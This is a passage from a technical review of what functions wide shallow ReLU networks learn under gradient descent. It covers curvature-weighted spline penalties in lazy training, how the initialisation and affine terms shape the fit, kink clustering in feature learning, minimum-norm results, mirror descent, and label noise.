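Let p(w, b) be the probability density of the initial hidden weights and biases, and let α(w, b) be n times the change in the output weight of a unit with hidden weight w and bias b. In the limit of infinite width, the trained function minus the initial function is

h(x) = ∫∫ α(w, b)·max(0, wx + b)·p(w, b) dw db,

and n times the sum of squared changes is

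∫∫ α(w, b)²·p(w, b) dw db.

A unit has its kink at x if b = −wx, and it changes the slope of h there by an amount proportional to α|w|. Replacing the bias by the kink position as the variable of integration brings in another factor |w|, because db = |w| dx. The second derivative is therefore

h''(x) = ∫ α(w, −wx)·w²·p(w, −wx) dw,

and the sum of squares becomes

∫ [∫ α(w, −wx)²·|w|·p(w, −wx) dw] dx.

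At each x, many units can supply the required h''(x), and we want the cheapest way to divide the work among them. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, h''(x)² is at most the inner integral of the cost times

ζ(x) = ∫ |w|³·p(w, −wx) dw.

The two sides are equal when α is proportional to |w|, so that units with larger hidden weights change their output weights more. The lowest possible cost is then

∫ h''(x)² / ζ(x) dx.

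The curvature weight ζ from the first section equals the density of kinks at x multiplied by the average squared hidden weight of the units whose kinks are there. Doubling the number of kinks near x halves the penalty for bending there.

The calculation treats each x separately and ignores the straight line that h'' leaves undetermined. This is justified if a free affine term supplies that line.

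### Why the square survives here

Sharing a bend equally among k similar units divides its penalty by k, as with the squared penalty on fixed hidden units described earlier. Lazy training therefore spreads every bend over all the nearby kinks.

A unit's slope change is the product of two weights. With weight decay on both layers, both weights can adapt and the penalty is proportional to the size of the slope change, so splitting the change among several units doesn't reduce the total penalty. If only one weight can change, the penalty is proportional to the square of the slope change.

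### Jin and Montúfar's theorem

The theorem covers gradient descent on the mean squared error, using all the data at every step and a small fixed step size. The initial hidden weights and biases can have any joint density whose tails fall off at least as fast as those of a normal distribution. For a sufficiently wide network, the trained function is then, with high probability, within a multiple of 1/√n of the interpolant with the lowest curvature penalty, where h is the interpolant minus the initial function f₀ and the integral runs over the part of the data range where ζ is positive. The theorem requires an adjustment to the data first: we have to subtract a particular straight line from the labels. In experiments with Gaussian initial weights and 20 to 1,280 hidden units, the error fell at about the predicted rate, which means that four times as many units roughly halve it. (With several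 inputs, polyharmonic splines take the place of cubic ones.)

The trained function depends on the initial function f₀, because the penalty applies only to the change from f₀. The minimiser is linear in the labels, so the trained function equals f₀ plus the spline through the labels, minus the spline through f₀'s values at the data points. Greater width makes each kink in f₀ smaller but does not remove this dependence, since n random terms of size 1/√n add up to a sum whose typical size does not shrink as n grows. For a common Gaussian initialisation, *Shallow Univariate ReLu Networks as Splines* calculates that the squared slope changes of f₀ add up to 4 on average at any width.

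Setting the initial output weights to zero makes f₀ zero, as does duplicating every hidden unit and giving each copy the opposite output weight. The examples below assume f₀ = 0.

### Uniform and Gaussian initial weights

If the hidden weights are uniform between −A and A and the biases are uniform between −B and B, ζ is constant for |x| up to B/A and falls as 1/x⁴ beyond that. If the data lie within the constant range and the affine term is free, training gives the natural cubic spline. The same result holds for hidden weights of 1 or −1 and uniform biases, except that ζ is zero for |x| beyond B.

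By default, the widely used software library PyTorch draws a hidden unit's initial weight and bias from the same range if there is one input, so ζ is constant only between −1 and 1. The example dataset extends to −2 and 2, and the penalty on bending at those points is 16 times as large. Heiss and colleagues assume that users scale and shift their inputs to fit between −1 and 1, and warn that the learned function can otherwise be far from the usual spline.

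For independent Gaussian weights and biases with mean zero and variances σ_w² and σ_b², Jin and Montúfar obtain

ζ(x) = 2σ_w³σ_b³ / (π(σ_b² + σ_w²x²)²).

With unit variances, the penalty on curvature is 25 times as large at x = 2 as at x = 0, the product of two factors of 5. The kink positions have a Cauchy distribution, whose density at 2 is a fifth of its density at 0. Units with kinks at 2 also have an average squared hidden weight a fifth as large as units with kinks at 0, because a distant kink usually comes from a small hidden weight.

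| Initial hidden weights and biases | Cost at x = 1 | Cost at x = 2 | Cost at x = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, weights in [−1, 1], biases in [−2, 2] | 1 | 1 | 16 |
| Uniform, both in [−1, 1] | 1 | 16 | 256 |
| Gaussian, both with variance 1 | 4 | 25 | 289 |
| Gaussian, weight variance 1, bias variance 0.1 | 121 | 1,681 | 25,921 |

All costs are for the same squared curvature, relative to its cost at x = 0.

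In every case, the second derivative of the optimal function is ζ(x) times a continuous function that is straight between neighbouring data points and zero at and beyond the outermost ones. If ζ is constant, this describes the natural cubic spline. Otherwise the function bends more where ζ is large and is nearly straight where ζ is small. For the example dataset with a free affine term, the two cases compare as follows:

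| | Constant ζ | Gaussian, unit variances |
|---|---|---|
| Second derivative at x = 0 | 1.71 | 2.20 |
| Second derivative at x = 1 | −1.93 | −1.57 |
| Value at x = −0.5 | −0.174 | −0.237 |
| Value at x = 0.5 | 0.513 | 0.624 |
| Value at x = 3 | 0.679 | 0.891 |

Both fits continue in a straight line outside the data, as does a minimum-norm fit with a free affine term. The slope of the minimum-norm fit outside the data depends only on the two outermost points, whereas the slopes of these two fits depend on all the data and on the initialisation.

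Where ζ is zero, there are no kinks and the change h must be straight. If every kink started to the left of x = 0, the network could not fit the example dataset without moving some of them, because (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 1) do not lie on a line. If ζ is small but not zero, an exact fit is possible but needs larger changes in the output weights. *Shallow Univariate ReLu Networks as Splines* reports that networks were harder to train when the initial kinks did not match the places where the target function bends.

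We can also choose the penalty first and derive the initialization from it. Jin and Montúfar show that any positive function with a finite integral can serve as ζ, up to a constant factor. To get a chosen ζ, we draw each unit's kink position k from the density proportional to ζ, draw its input weight w independently, and set its bias to b = −wk. Jin and Montúfar suggest first estimating where the target function bends most and putting more kinks there.

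### Stopping before the fit is exact

Halfway through training, the function is close to a smoothing spline, which trades misfit against curvature. After t steps with learning rate η/n, Jin and Montúfar show that it approximately minimises

Σ (f(xⱼ) − yⱼ)² + (1/(ηt))·∫ (f''(x) − f₀''(x))² / ζ(x) dx.

Training twice as long halves the weight of the curvature penalty. As t grows, the function approaches the interpolating spline.

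Heiss and colleagues examine how close this correspondence is for networks whose hidden layer stays fixed. They compare training for a time T with ridge regression, which adds λ times the sum of squared output weights to the squared error. Both methods split the labels into independent patterns, each with a strength s that depends on the hidden units. Training for time T fits a fraction 1 − e^(−2Ts) of each pattern, and ridge regression fits a fraction s/(s + λ).

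No choice of λ makes these fractions equal for every s. The usual rule is λ = 1/T, but Heiss and colleagues propose λ = 1/(2T(e − 1)), or about 0.29/T. With their λ, both methods fit 63% of any pattern with s = 1/(2T), the strength that training is fitting fastest at time T. Training has fitted more than 99.99% of a pattern ten times as strong, while ridge regression fits 94.5%. For a pattern a tenth as strong, training has fitted 9.5% and ridge regression fits 14.7%. Early stopping therefore separates strong patterns from weak ones more sharply than ridge regression does. The strong patterns are the smooth ones, and noise consists largely of weak ones, so training fits the overall shape first.

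Heiss and colleagues trained the output weights of a network with 4,096 fixed hidden units for 32,768 steps on 16 noisy samples of sin(πx) between −1 and 1. They also computed the ridge solution and the smoothing spline with the matching penalties. The three curves almost coincided between −1 and 1 but separated far outside the data.

### Weight decay on the output weights alone

The separation outside the data comes from the straight line that we have so far treated as free. Heiss and colleagues include its cost in their main theorem, which concerns random hidden units that stay fixed and an explicit ridge penalty on the output weights. They split the function into f₊, the part that right-facing units supply, and f₋, the part from left-facing units. The first part must vanish on the far left and the second on the far right. For a symmetric initialisation, the penalty is proportional to the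 smallest value of

∫ (f₊''(x)² + f₋''(x)²) / ζ(x) dx

over all such splits of f. As the width grows, the network and its slope converge to the function that minimises the loss plus this penalty, uniformly on every bounded interval. The multiplier of the ridge penalty has to grow in proportion to n, because the same function needs a smaller sum of squares when more units share the work. The proof assumes that all the kinks lie in a bounded interval, but it allows many losses besides squared error.

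If the ridge penalty then goes to zero, the solution approaches an exact fit to the training points. Gradient descent on the output weights, starting from zero, reaches the same fit, so the split penalty also applies to lazy training.

The earlier derivation for weight decay on both layers also divided f'' between right-facing and left-facing units. There, an uneven split was usually free, because only absolute values counted. With squares, an uneven split always costs something. If D = f₊'' − f₋'' is the imbalance at a point, then

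2(f₊''² + f₋''²) = f''² + D².

The even split, D = 0, has the lowest penalty, but it produces only one particular straight line along with the required curvature, and any other line requires an uneven split.

### The cost of slope and height

*Implicit Bias of Mirror Flow for Shallow Neural Networks in Univariate Regression* (Liang and Montúfar, 2024) calculates this extra penalty for hidden weights that start at 1 or −1 with equal probability and biases drawn from a symmetric distribution. In this setting, ζ is the density of the initial biases. The theorem covers a family of training algorithms that includes gradient flow.

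The formula is easiest to read in terms of the two lines that h approaches at its ends. Call them m₊x + q₊ on the far right and m₋x + q₋ on the far left. The imbalance D must integrate to m₊ + m₋, and k·D(k) must integrate to −(q₊ + q₋). The cheapest D that satisfies both conditions gives a total penalty of

∫ h''(x)² / ζ(x) dx + (m₊ + m₋)² + (q₊ + q₋)² / E[b²],

where E[b²] is the average squared initial bias. The second term penalises slopes that do not cancel, and the third does the same for the heights at which the two end lines cross the vertical axis. Both terms are zero for the V-shaped function |x|, whose end lines are x and −x. A straight line of slope s through the origin costs 4s², and the constant function 1 costs 4/E[b²].

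The penalty applies to constant shifts even though the network has an output constant c, because c is a single parameter with the same learning rate as the others. To raise the function by 1 on its own, c would have to move by 1, a squared change of 1. The n output weights can achieve the same rise by changing by about 1/n each, and the squares of these changes add up to only about 1/n. In a wide network, c therefore hardly moves. The same holds for a skip connection. Liang and Montúfar recover the pure curvature penalty for a network with a free affine term by assuming that the affine term trains much faster than everything else, for example with a far larger learning rate.

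The points (−1, 1) and (1, 1) show what happens without this help. Let the biases be uniform between −2 and 2, so that E[b²] = 4/3. The constant function 1 fits the points with a penalty of 3, while the optimal fit has a penalty of 4/3. The optimal fit dips to 0.92 at x = 0 and rises to 1.28 at x = 2 and 1.69 at x = 3. Bending upwards gives the end lines opposite slopes and lowers the points where they cross the vertical axis, which reduces the penalty by more than the curvature adds.

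The fit also bends outside the data, between −2 and −1 and between 1 and 2, where it would be straight with a free affine term. Without that term, the fit of a lazily trained network keeps bending beyond the outermost points wherever there are kinks.

### Raising every label changes the shape of the fit

Liang and Montúfar tested the prediction with networks of 4,860 hidden units, uniform initial biases, and output weights and an output constant that started at zero. They trained the networks by gradient descent on five datasets that differed only by a vertical shift. The trained function matched the natural cubic spline only for very specific data. In general, its slopes at the far left and far right had opposite signs. The function was U-shaped when the data lay above the x-axis and an inverted U when the data lay below it.

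This pattern arises because the learned function is linear in the labels when the network starts at zero. Raising every label by 10 therefore adds ten times the function the network would learn if every label were 1. That function is U-shaped, as in the two-point example. The table shows the effect for the example dataset, with hidden weights of 1 or −1 and biases uniform between −2 and 2. For the shifted datasets, it gives the prediction after undoing the shift.

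| | x = −3 | x = −0.5 | x = 0.5 | x = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural cubic spline | 2.18 | −0.17 | 0.51 | 0.68 |
| Original labels | 2.10 | −0.18 | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| Labels raised by 10 | 3.60 | −0.13 | 0.57 | 2.30 |
| Labels lowered by 10 | 0.60 | −0.23 | 0.47 | −0.70 |

Between the data points, even a shift much larger than the variation in the labels changes the predictions by only about 0.05. One unit outside the data, the same shift changes them by 1.5, and the change keeps growing further out. With only two data points, the effect between them is larger, as the dip to 0.92 shows.

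If the range of the initial biases is much wider than the range of the data, the two extra terms have little influence, and the fit on any fixed interval approaches the natural cubic spline. But fewer kinks then lie near the data, so the network has to be wider to approximate a smooth function equally well.

Jin and Montúfar had already noticed part of this. Their theorem concerns adjusted labels, but most of their experiments used the original ones, and the trained networks agreed well with the predicted spline. They measured the error only within the range of the data, where the table suggests it should be small. When they added the line 10x + 10 to the labels, the error stopped falling beyond 1,280 hidden units, so the limit of the trained networks was slightly different from the spline.

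Subtracting the ordinary regression line from the labels first, as they recommend in practice, removes most of the problem. It is not the exact adjustment the theorem requires, which depends on the solution itself. Liang and Montúfar call that adjustment intractable, and their formula does not need it.

### Were the earlier cubic-spline results wrong?

According to Liang and Montúfar, three earlier papers suggested that lazily trained networks are close to cubic splines but overlooked the need to adjust the data or add a skip connection. This criticism fits some of the papers better than others.

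The theorem of Williams and colleagues states a pure curvature penalty, but leaves out a condition that its proof uses. The proof works with functions whose value and slope are both zero at one end of the range of kinks, so one cannot add a straight line without affecting the penalty. Heiss and colleagues objected to this omission, and pointed out that when all labels are 1, the theorem predicts a straight line, although the correct function is U-shaped outside the data. The theorem's formula for the curvature weight also has |w| where it should have |w|³, which Jin and Montúfar attribute to a typo. For Gaussian weights with unit variances, the error would make the penalty on curvature 5 times as large at x = 2 as at x = 0, instead of 25 times.

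Heiss and colleagues are also on the list, but their theorem includes the necessary conditions at both ends. They describe the ordinary smoothing spline as an approximation for data between −1 and 1, show that the network differs from it further out, and suggest adding a direct affine link from input to output to correct this. Only their abstract omits the qualification, saying that the trained network converges to the smooth spline interpolation.

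The third paper is the 2022 journal version of *Shallow Univariate ReLu Networks as Splines*. Liang and Montúfar object that it makes an incorrect assumption about the initial kinks in the infinite-width limit. The 2020 preprint notes that the network lacks the free polynomial of a standard spline formula, and that adding a linear one would turn it into a residual network, which has skip connections.

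### A different scaling allows corners at the data points

All these results depend on the standard parametrisation. Much of the theory of wide networks uses the NTK parametrisation, named after the neural tangent kernel. This kernel is a function that describes how training on one input changes the output at another. In the NTK parametrisation, the output weights start at ordinary size, and a fixed factor 1/√n multiplies the sum over the n hidden units. The network can represent the same functions, but gradient descent takes a different path. Changing a hidden weight has about as much influence as changing an output weight, so both layers contribute to the fit even though every parameter still moves very little.

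Jin and Montúfar note that their penalty does not apply in this case. Williams and colleagues calculate the additional term in the kernel and the corresponding penalty. The representation with the smallest penalty now splits the function into several parts. The penalty on one part depends on its squared second derivative, as before, and the penalty on the others depends only on squared first-order terms such as the slope.

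A small change in a hidden bias moves the unit's kink, which to first order adds a small step to the function there. Many small steps at different places can add up to a function with sharp corners. With uniform biases, the additional kernel term has a corner wherever its two inputs coincide, so the learned function can have corners at the data points. The term is proportional to the average squared initial output weight. If the output weights start at zero, the term vanishes in the infinite-width limit and the fits are smooth again.

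## What training selects when hidden units move

In lazy training the kinks stay almost where they started, while in feature learning they move. Which of these happens depends on the size of the initial output weights relative to the hidden weights, and on the overall scale of all the initial weights.

### A quantity that each unit keeps throughout training

For a hidden unit a·max(0, wx + b), Williams and colleagues track

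δ = a² − w² − b²,

which is positive if the output weight outweighs the hidden weight and bias, and negative if they outweigh it. Under gradient flow, δ never changes. To see why, let G₀ be the sum of the errors y − f(x) over the data points where the unit is active, and G₁ the sum of the same errors multiplied by x. If the loss is half the sum of squared errors, the parameters change at the rates

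a′ = wG₁ + bG₀, w′ = aG₁ and b′ = aG₀.

It follows that aa′ = ww′ + bb′, so a² and w² + b² always change by the same amount.

These rates also give the speed of the kink at k = −b/w:

k′ = −(a/w)·(G₀ + kG₁).

Multiplying w and b by 10 and dividing a by 10 leaves the function unchanged, but the kink initially moves 100 times more slowly, while the unit's slope change can adjust up to 100 times faster. Very negative values of δ therefore lead to lazy training. With very large positive values, training fits the data almost entirely by changing the hidden weights and biases. When Williams and colleagues increased δ in fits to a sine curve, kinks clustered at the data points.

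If δ is zero, the start is balanced, and the overall scale matters. A balanced unit turns (its ratio of w to b changes) at a speed that does not depend on its size, but it grows at a rate proportional to its current size. A tiny unit therefore has plenty of time to turn before it noticeably affects the output.

Width also matters if a fixed factor multiplies the sum over the n units. With a factor of 1/n, the units move substantially at any width. If the factor shrinks more slowly than 1/n, each unit needs to move less as the network gets wider, and training becomes lazy.

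### Why kinks gather at data points

When a kink crosses a data point, that point enters or leaves the sums G₀ and G₁, so the kink's velocity changes abruptly. The point attracts the kink if the kink moves toward it from just either side.

Suppose the network is 0.3 too high at the example dataset's point (0, 0) and 0.1 too low at x = 1 and x = 2. Consider a right-facing unit that bends the function upwards. If its kink is just left of 0, the unit is active at all three points, whose errors (target minus output) add up to −0.1, so the kink moves right. If its kink is just right of 0, the unit is active only at the last two points, whose errors add up to 0.2, so the kink moves left. Upward bends of this kind therefore collect at x = 0, where they help correct a function that is too high at the corner and too low beyond it. The same errors drive right-facing downward bends away from x = 0.

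Williams and colleagues give the general rule that kinks gather where the error is large and opposite in sign to a weighted average of the neighbouring errors. A function that bends sharply at data points and little between them is close to a linear spline. But the forces on the kinks weaken as the errors shrink, so a kink can stop before it reaches a data point, and the rule describes a tendency without determining the final function.

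### Intermediate and very small scales

*Shallow Univariate ReLu Networks as Splines* tests this with a factor α that scales up the initial hidden weights and biases relative to the output weights. The networks fitted random data, and the table gives the root-mean-square distance between the trained function and each spline, averaged over five runs. One set of runs used a uniform initialisation, and the other used the He initialisation, whose Gaussian weights put most kinks near the origin.

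| α | Uniform: distance to linear spline | Uniform: distance to cubic spline | He: distance to linear spline | He: distance to cubic spline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.08 |

Large values of α gave nearly the natural cubic spline. The linear spline appeared only at α = 3 with the uniform initialisation. One reason is that kinks do not move far. In a separate test on a sine curve, spreading the initial kinks evenly over the data lowered the average test loss from 4.1 to 2.3.

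At smaller α, the kinks formed tighter clusters, but only at some data points. A cluster could stay at a point for some time and then suddenly move on or split in two. This happens because the errors change during training, so a point that attracted kinks can start to repel them or let them pass. The paper describes the result as an underfitting linear spline, which is odd because it also reports training these networks to almost zero loss.

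### Does a small start lead to the smallest norm?

A function whose kinks form a few tight clusters is not necessarily a minimum-norm interpolant, though it looks much like one with penalised biases. The earlier results only identify the functions with the lowest norm, and training may not reach them even with weight decay. Without weight decay, the objective does not include the norm, so a low norm could only come from the path that training takes.

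Boursier, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion (2022), in *Gradient flow dynamics of shallow ReLU networks for square loss*, proved that unpenalised training minimises the norm in the special case where the inputs are orthogonal vectors and the initial weights are balanced and extremely small. To include a hidden bias, we write an input x as the vector (x, 1). Two such vectors are orthogonal only if the product of their x-values is −1, so when inputs are single numbers the theorem covers at most two data points.

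Their example uses (−0.5, −1) and (2, 1), with 60 hidden units and initial weights of about 10⁻⁷. While all the units are still tiny, they turn towards a few directions. Units with positive output weights then grow until they fit the point with the positive label. After a long pause, the units with negative output weights fit the other point. Gradient descent left the first plateau after about 5,000 steps and the second after about 11,000. The learned function is

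f(x) = max(0, 0.4x + 0.2) − max(0, 0.8 − 0.4x).

This function has slope 0.8 between the data points and 0.4 outside them. When the biases are penalised, its norm is 1.34, compared with 1.99 for the straight line through the two points. It also has the lowest possible norm when the biases are not penalised, because its outer slopes add up to the slope of the line, which is the condition derived earlier for data on a line.

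For more orthogonal inputs, the minimum-norm network needs only one unit for all the positive labels and one for all the negative ones. Gradient flow reaches this network if and only if some initial unit with a positive output weight is active at every point with a positive label, and some initial unit with a negative output weight is active at every point with a negative label. A randomly chosen unit is active at each point with probability ½, so the width has to grow exponentially with the number of data points N. The initial scale also has to be exponentially small in N.

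### Narrower networks come close to the minimum

Town, Lewis and colleagues (2026), in *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks on Orthogonal Data*, studied more realistic widths, from about log N up to well below 2^(N/2). As the initial scale goes to zero, training becomes a series of jumps. At each jump, one unit grows from almost nothing and fits every remaining point that has the right sign and activates it. That unit then stops changing, and the other units respond only to the points left. In a test with six units and 64 orthogonal inputs, the loss dropped at the times an algorithm had predicted without training the network.

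Dividing the points among several units raises the norm, though not by much. Suppose all N labels are 1 and all inputs have length 1. A single unit can fit them with norm √N. If each new unit fits half of the remaining points instead, the norm is

√(N/2) + √(N/4) + √(N/8) + …,

or about 2.4·√N. Town and colleagues prove that the norm stays within a constant factor of the minimum in their setting. They also cite a 2025 result by Boursier and co-authors that networks narrower than about 2^N miss the exact minimum with high probability.

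Training can come close to the minimum-norm weights even when the data are only nearly orthogonal, as random inputs with many coordinates are. Lai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent*, analysed one or two units with fixed output weights on such data. For d independent coordinates of equal variance, with d at least of order N², the distance between the trained weights and the minimum-norm weights is of order √(N/d). This is both an upper and a lower bound, so training gets close to the minimum-norm weights but does not reach them.

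### A single unit can already miss it

Vardi and Shamir (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in ReLU Networks with the Square Loss*, found a counterexample with one ReLU, three inputs and no separate output weight. The data are (3, −1, 0) with label 16, (4, 2, 0) with label 18 and (0, 2, 2) with label 0. The shortest weight vector that fits them is (5, −1, 0).

Training starts with all three weights at zero. The second weight first rises, although it must eventually fall to −1. While it is positive, the output at the third data point is too high, and correcting this pushes the third weight below zero. The unit then becomes inactive at that point, and the third weight stops changing. Training ends with the weights at (5, −1, s), where s is between −0.12 and −0.1.

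This vector is less than 0.03% longer than the shortest one, but the example helps show that no penalty on the weights alone can describe exactly what training selects. Replacing (0, 2, 2) with (0, 5, 5) changes the value of s that training reaches, although the old solution still fits the data. If training always minimised some function of the weights, that function would have to have the same value at both solutions. By rotating and rescaling the data, Vardi and Shamir extend this to all nonzero weight vectors, so the function must be constant.

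An approximate description is still possible. Gradient flow on a single ReLU never moves the weights further from any exact fit. If training starts at zero and reaches an exact fit, the final weight vector is therefore at most twice as long as the shortest one that fits exactly. Vardi and Shamir reach a similar negative conclusion for a hidden unit with its own output weight, but their proof relies on an assumption supported only by experiments.

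### Fewer units can mean a larger norm

In Vardi and Shamir's example, the excess norm is almost accidental. *Learning a Neuron by a Shallow ReLU Network* (Chistikov, Englert and Lazić, 2023) describes a case where training consistently favours something other than minimum norm. One "teacher" unit generates all the labels, and every input vector lies within 45 degrees of the teacher's weight vector. The network can have any width, as long as at least one unit with a positive output weight is initially active at some data point.

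If the initial weights are balanced and small enough, units with negative output weights turn away from the data and switch off. The active units with positive output weights form a bundle, which grows and turns without splitting. As the initial scale goes to zero, the whole bundle ends up pointing in the teacher's direction, so the network computes the same function as the teacher.

One unit could do the same job, but other networks can sometimes fit the data with a smaller norm. Suppose the teacher is max(0, 2x₁ − x₃), and the inputs are (2, 1, 0), (3, −1, 0) and (40, 0, 1), with labels 4, 6 and 79. The teacher has norm √5, or about 2.24. The network

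1.975·max(0, x₁) + 0.05·max(0, x₂) + 0.075·max(0, −x₂)

fits the same three points with norm 2.10. The teacher's weight on x₃ is expensive and only lowers the last output from 80 to 79. It is cheaper to reduce the weight on x₁ slightly and make up the difference at the other two points with two small units, each active at only one of them.

Chistikov and colleagues give an exact condition for when this happens if there are as many data points as input coordinates. It never happens for two points on a line with a hidden bias, so the counterexample needs more input coordinates or more data points. They present the result as evidence against a conjecture by Boursier and colleagues that training from small weights minimises the norm even when the data are not orthogonal. In experiments with 200 hidden units, the active units aligned more closely when the initial weights were smaller, even though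 some data points were more than 45 degrees from the teacher.

The results for training without weight decay rest on quite different assumptions:

| Result | Data | Network and start | What training reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boursier and colleagues | Orthogonal inputs | Width exponential in N for random starts; balanced, scale exponentially small in N | Minimum norm |
| Town and colleagues | Orthogonal inputs | Width from about log N to well below 2^(N/2); balanced, scale going to zero | Norm within a constant factor of the minimum |
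| Lai and colleagues | Random inputs, d at least of order N² | One or two units, output weights fixed | Close to the minimum, but not at it |
| Vardi and Shamir | Three points, three inputs | One unit without an output weight, starting at zero | Slightly above the minimum |
| Chistikov and colleagues | Labels from one unit, inputs within 45° of it | Any width; balanced, scale exponentially small in N | One direction, sometimes above the minimum |

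None of these theorems covers an ordinary dataset with one input, such as the five-point example. Town and colleagues still describe the implicit bias of ReLU networks in regression as "largely open". Experiments suggest that the learned function won't necessarily have the fewest possible kinks. In *Mean-field Analysis of Piecewise Linear Solutions for Wide ReLU Networks*, Shevchenko, Kungurtsev and Mondelli (2021) trained a network with 1,000 hidden units, without a penalty, on a small dataset that a function with one kink can fit. The learned function had two.

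### Training with weight decay

Weight decay adds the norm to the objective, but it doesn't guarantee that training reaches the minimum. Williams and colleagues point out that a 2018 theorem by Chizat and Bach applies to infinitely wide networks when the penalty includes the biases. Under the theorem, gradient flow converges to a global minimum if the initial units are suitably distributed.

The main theorem of Shevchenko and colleagues covers stochastic gradient descent, which uses randomly chosen examples at each step, with weight decay on all parameters and added random noise. It applies to one-input networks whose output is the average over the units, in the limit of infinite width. The noise adds a term to the objective that decreases as the parameters spread out. This objective has a single minimiser, and training converges to it from a wide range of initial distributions, which need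 not be small or balanced.

As the noise goes to zero, the learned function becomes piecewise linear, with at most three kinks between neighbouring data points. Three are possible only if two of them are at the data points. The proof uses the remaining errors divided by λ, which play the same role as the multipliers in the earlier proof that the linear spline is optimal. With penalised biases, a kink can remain at k only if a unit's weighted sum reaches √(1 + k²) in absolute value, which can happen at only a few places in each gap.

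This is weaker than saying that training finds the minimum-norm interpolant, which has at most one kink per gap when there is a free affine term. Shevchenko and colleagues do not prove that the function settles on a single limit as the noise vanishes, though their simulations suggest it does. They also do not prove that such a limit would minimise the noise-free objective. A result for infinite width also does not rule out bad local minima in a finite network, such as those Drabik and colleagues found for classifiers without a free affine term.

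## How the optimiser changes the penalty

Most of the results so far on training without weight decay assume gradient descent with very small steps and fixed labels. A different update rule, random noise in the labels or larger steps can change the penalty on curvature, or create one where there was none.

### Mirror descent and its potential

A step of gradient descent lowers a linear approximation of the loss while staying close to the current parameters in squared distance. Mirror descent replaces the squared distance with a measure derived from a convex function Φ of the parameters, called the potential. If G is the gradient of the loss at the current parameters θ, and η is the learning rate, the next parameters θ′ minimise

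η·G·θ′ + [Φ(θ′) − Φ(θ) − ∇Φ(θ)·(θ′ − θ)].

The bracket is the Bregman divergence, which measures how far Φ at θ′ lies above its tangent at θ. If Φ is half the sum of squares, the bracket is half the squared distance between θ and θ′, and the rule is ordinary gradient descent.

For a model that is linear in its parameters, mirror descent with tiny steps ends at the exact fit with the lowest divergence from the starting point. Suppose the output u + 2v should equal 5 and training starts at (0, 0). Gradient descent ends at (1, 2). Mirror descent with the potential u² + u⁴ + v² + v⁴ ends near (1.39, 1.80), because the fourth powers penalise one large change more than two moderate ones. If the output should equal 0.05 instead, the fourth powers are negligible and both methods end at about (0.01, 0.02).

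Liang and Montúfar show that in a wide network under the standard parametrisation, no parameter moves by more than a multiple of 1/√n. Over such a short range a smooth potential is almost quadratic, so as the width grows, the trained function approaches the one that gradient descent would give. Their theorem covers potentials that apply the same function φ to each parameter's change and sum the results, provided φ″ is continuous and positive. In their experiments, the potentials z², |z|³ + z² and z⁴ + z² led to the same functions, and the parameters also followed overlapping paths.

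### Potentials that scale with the width

Liang and Montúfar preserve the influence of the potential by applying φ to n times each parameter's change and dividing the sum by n². An output weight changes by about 1/n in lazy training, so n times this change stays about the same size at any width. The full shape of φ therefore matters even though the parameters themselves hardly move.

The theorem for this case concerns networks with units a·|wx + b| in place of ReLUs. The hidden weights start at 1 or −1, and the biases come from a bounded, symmetric distribution with density p. In the limit of infinite width, the change h from the initial function to the trained one minimises

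∫ D(h''(x)/(2p(x)))·p(x) dx, where D(z) = φ(z) − φ(0) − φ′(0)z.

The slope of an absolute-value unit changes at its kink by twice its output weight, and p(x) is the density of kinks at x. The argument of D is therefore the scaled weight change required of each unit with a kink near x. With φ(z) = z², the integral is a quarter of the quadratic lazy-training penalty.

ReLU networks are harder to analyse because they also have to divide each bend between right-facing and left-facing units to produce the correct straight line. When the potential is a square, the penalty splits into separate terms for the line and the curvature, but for other potentials it generally does not. The theorem also requires φ to include a sufficiently large multiple of z², although the formula still matched experiments in which the multiple was fairly small.

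To see what the exponent does, suppose the slope has to rise by 4 over two stretches of length 1. The second derivative can be 2 on both stretches, or 1 on one and 3 on the other. For a kink density of ½, and leaving out a constant factor, the costs are:

| φ(z) | Second derivative 2 and 2 | Second derivative 1 and 3 | Extra cost of the uneven bend |
|---|---|---|---|
| z² | 8 | 10 | 25% |
| \|z\|³ + z² | 24 | 38 | 58% |
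| z⁴ + z² | 40 | 92 | 130% |

Higher exponents thus favour moderate curvature over a mixture of very gentle and very sharp bends. In networks of 4,860 units, Liang and Montúfar found that the second derivative took more extreme values, both small and large, with exponent 2, and clustered at moderate values with exponent 4. Changing the initial biases from uniform to Gaussian instead concentrated the curvature near the origin, because the initialisation determines how heavily curvature is penalised at each location, while the potential determines how the penalty depends on the curvature's size.

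A mixed potential such as z⁴ + z² also makes the shape of the learned function depend on the scale of the labels, because z² dominates the penalty when the labels are small and z⁴ dominates when they are large. Doubling all the labels therefore doesn't double the learned function, whereas it does for gradient descent from zero.

### Noise in the labels

Label noise can create a penalty even with plain gradient steps. *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process* (Blanc, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) studies stochastic gradient descent in which each step uses one random example and adds fresh noise to its label.

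A model with two parameters and output uv shows the effect. Let the target be 1 and the loss half the squared error, so that every pair with uv = 1 is an exact fit. If e is the output minus the noisy label, a step changes u by −ηev and v by −ηeu. Multiplying out gives

new (u² − v²) = (1 − η²e²)·old (u² − v²).

Without noise, e goes to zero and u² − v² stops changing, so the final fit depends on the starting values of u and v. Noise keeps e fluctuating, which shrinks u² − v² until u = v = 1 or u = v = −1. With a learning rate of 0.01 and noise of variance 1, u² − v² halves about every 6,900 steps, while the misfit halves in at most about 35 steps.

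These end points minimise u² + v² among the exact fits, and u² + v² is the squared length of the output's gradient with respect to the parameters. Blanc and colleagues prove that the same holds for any network with smooth activations. Once training is close to an exact fit, it drifts along the set of exact fits in the direction that lowers

(|∇f(x₁)|² + … + |∇f(x_N)|²)/N,

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to all the parameters. The noise keeps shaking the parameters in directions that change the outputs at the data points, and the loss keeps pulling them back. In directions that preserve the fit nothing pulls back, so a small second-order effect can build up. *Doubly Stochastic Models* (2023) arrives at the same penalty by comparing the noise in training with and without label noise.

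If only the output weights are trainable, the gradient of the network's output does not depend on them, so the penalty is constant. Label noise therefore does not favour simpler functions in a network with fixed hidden units.

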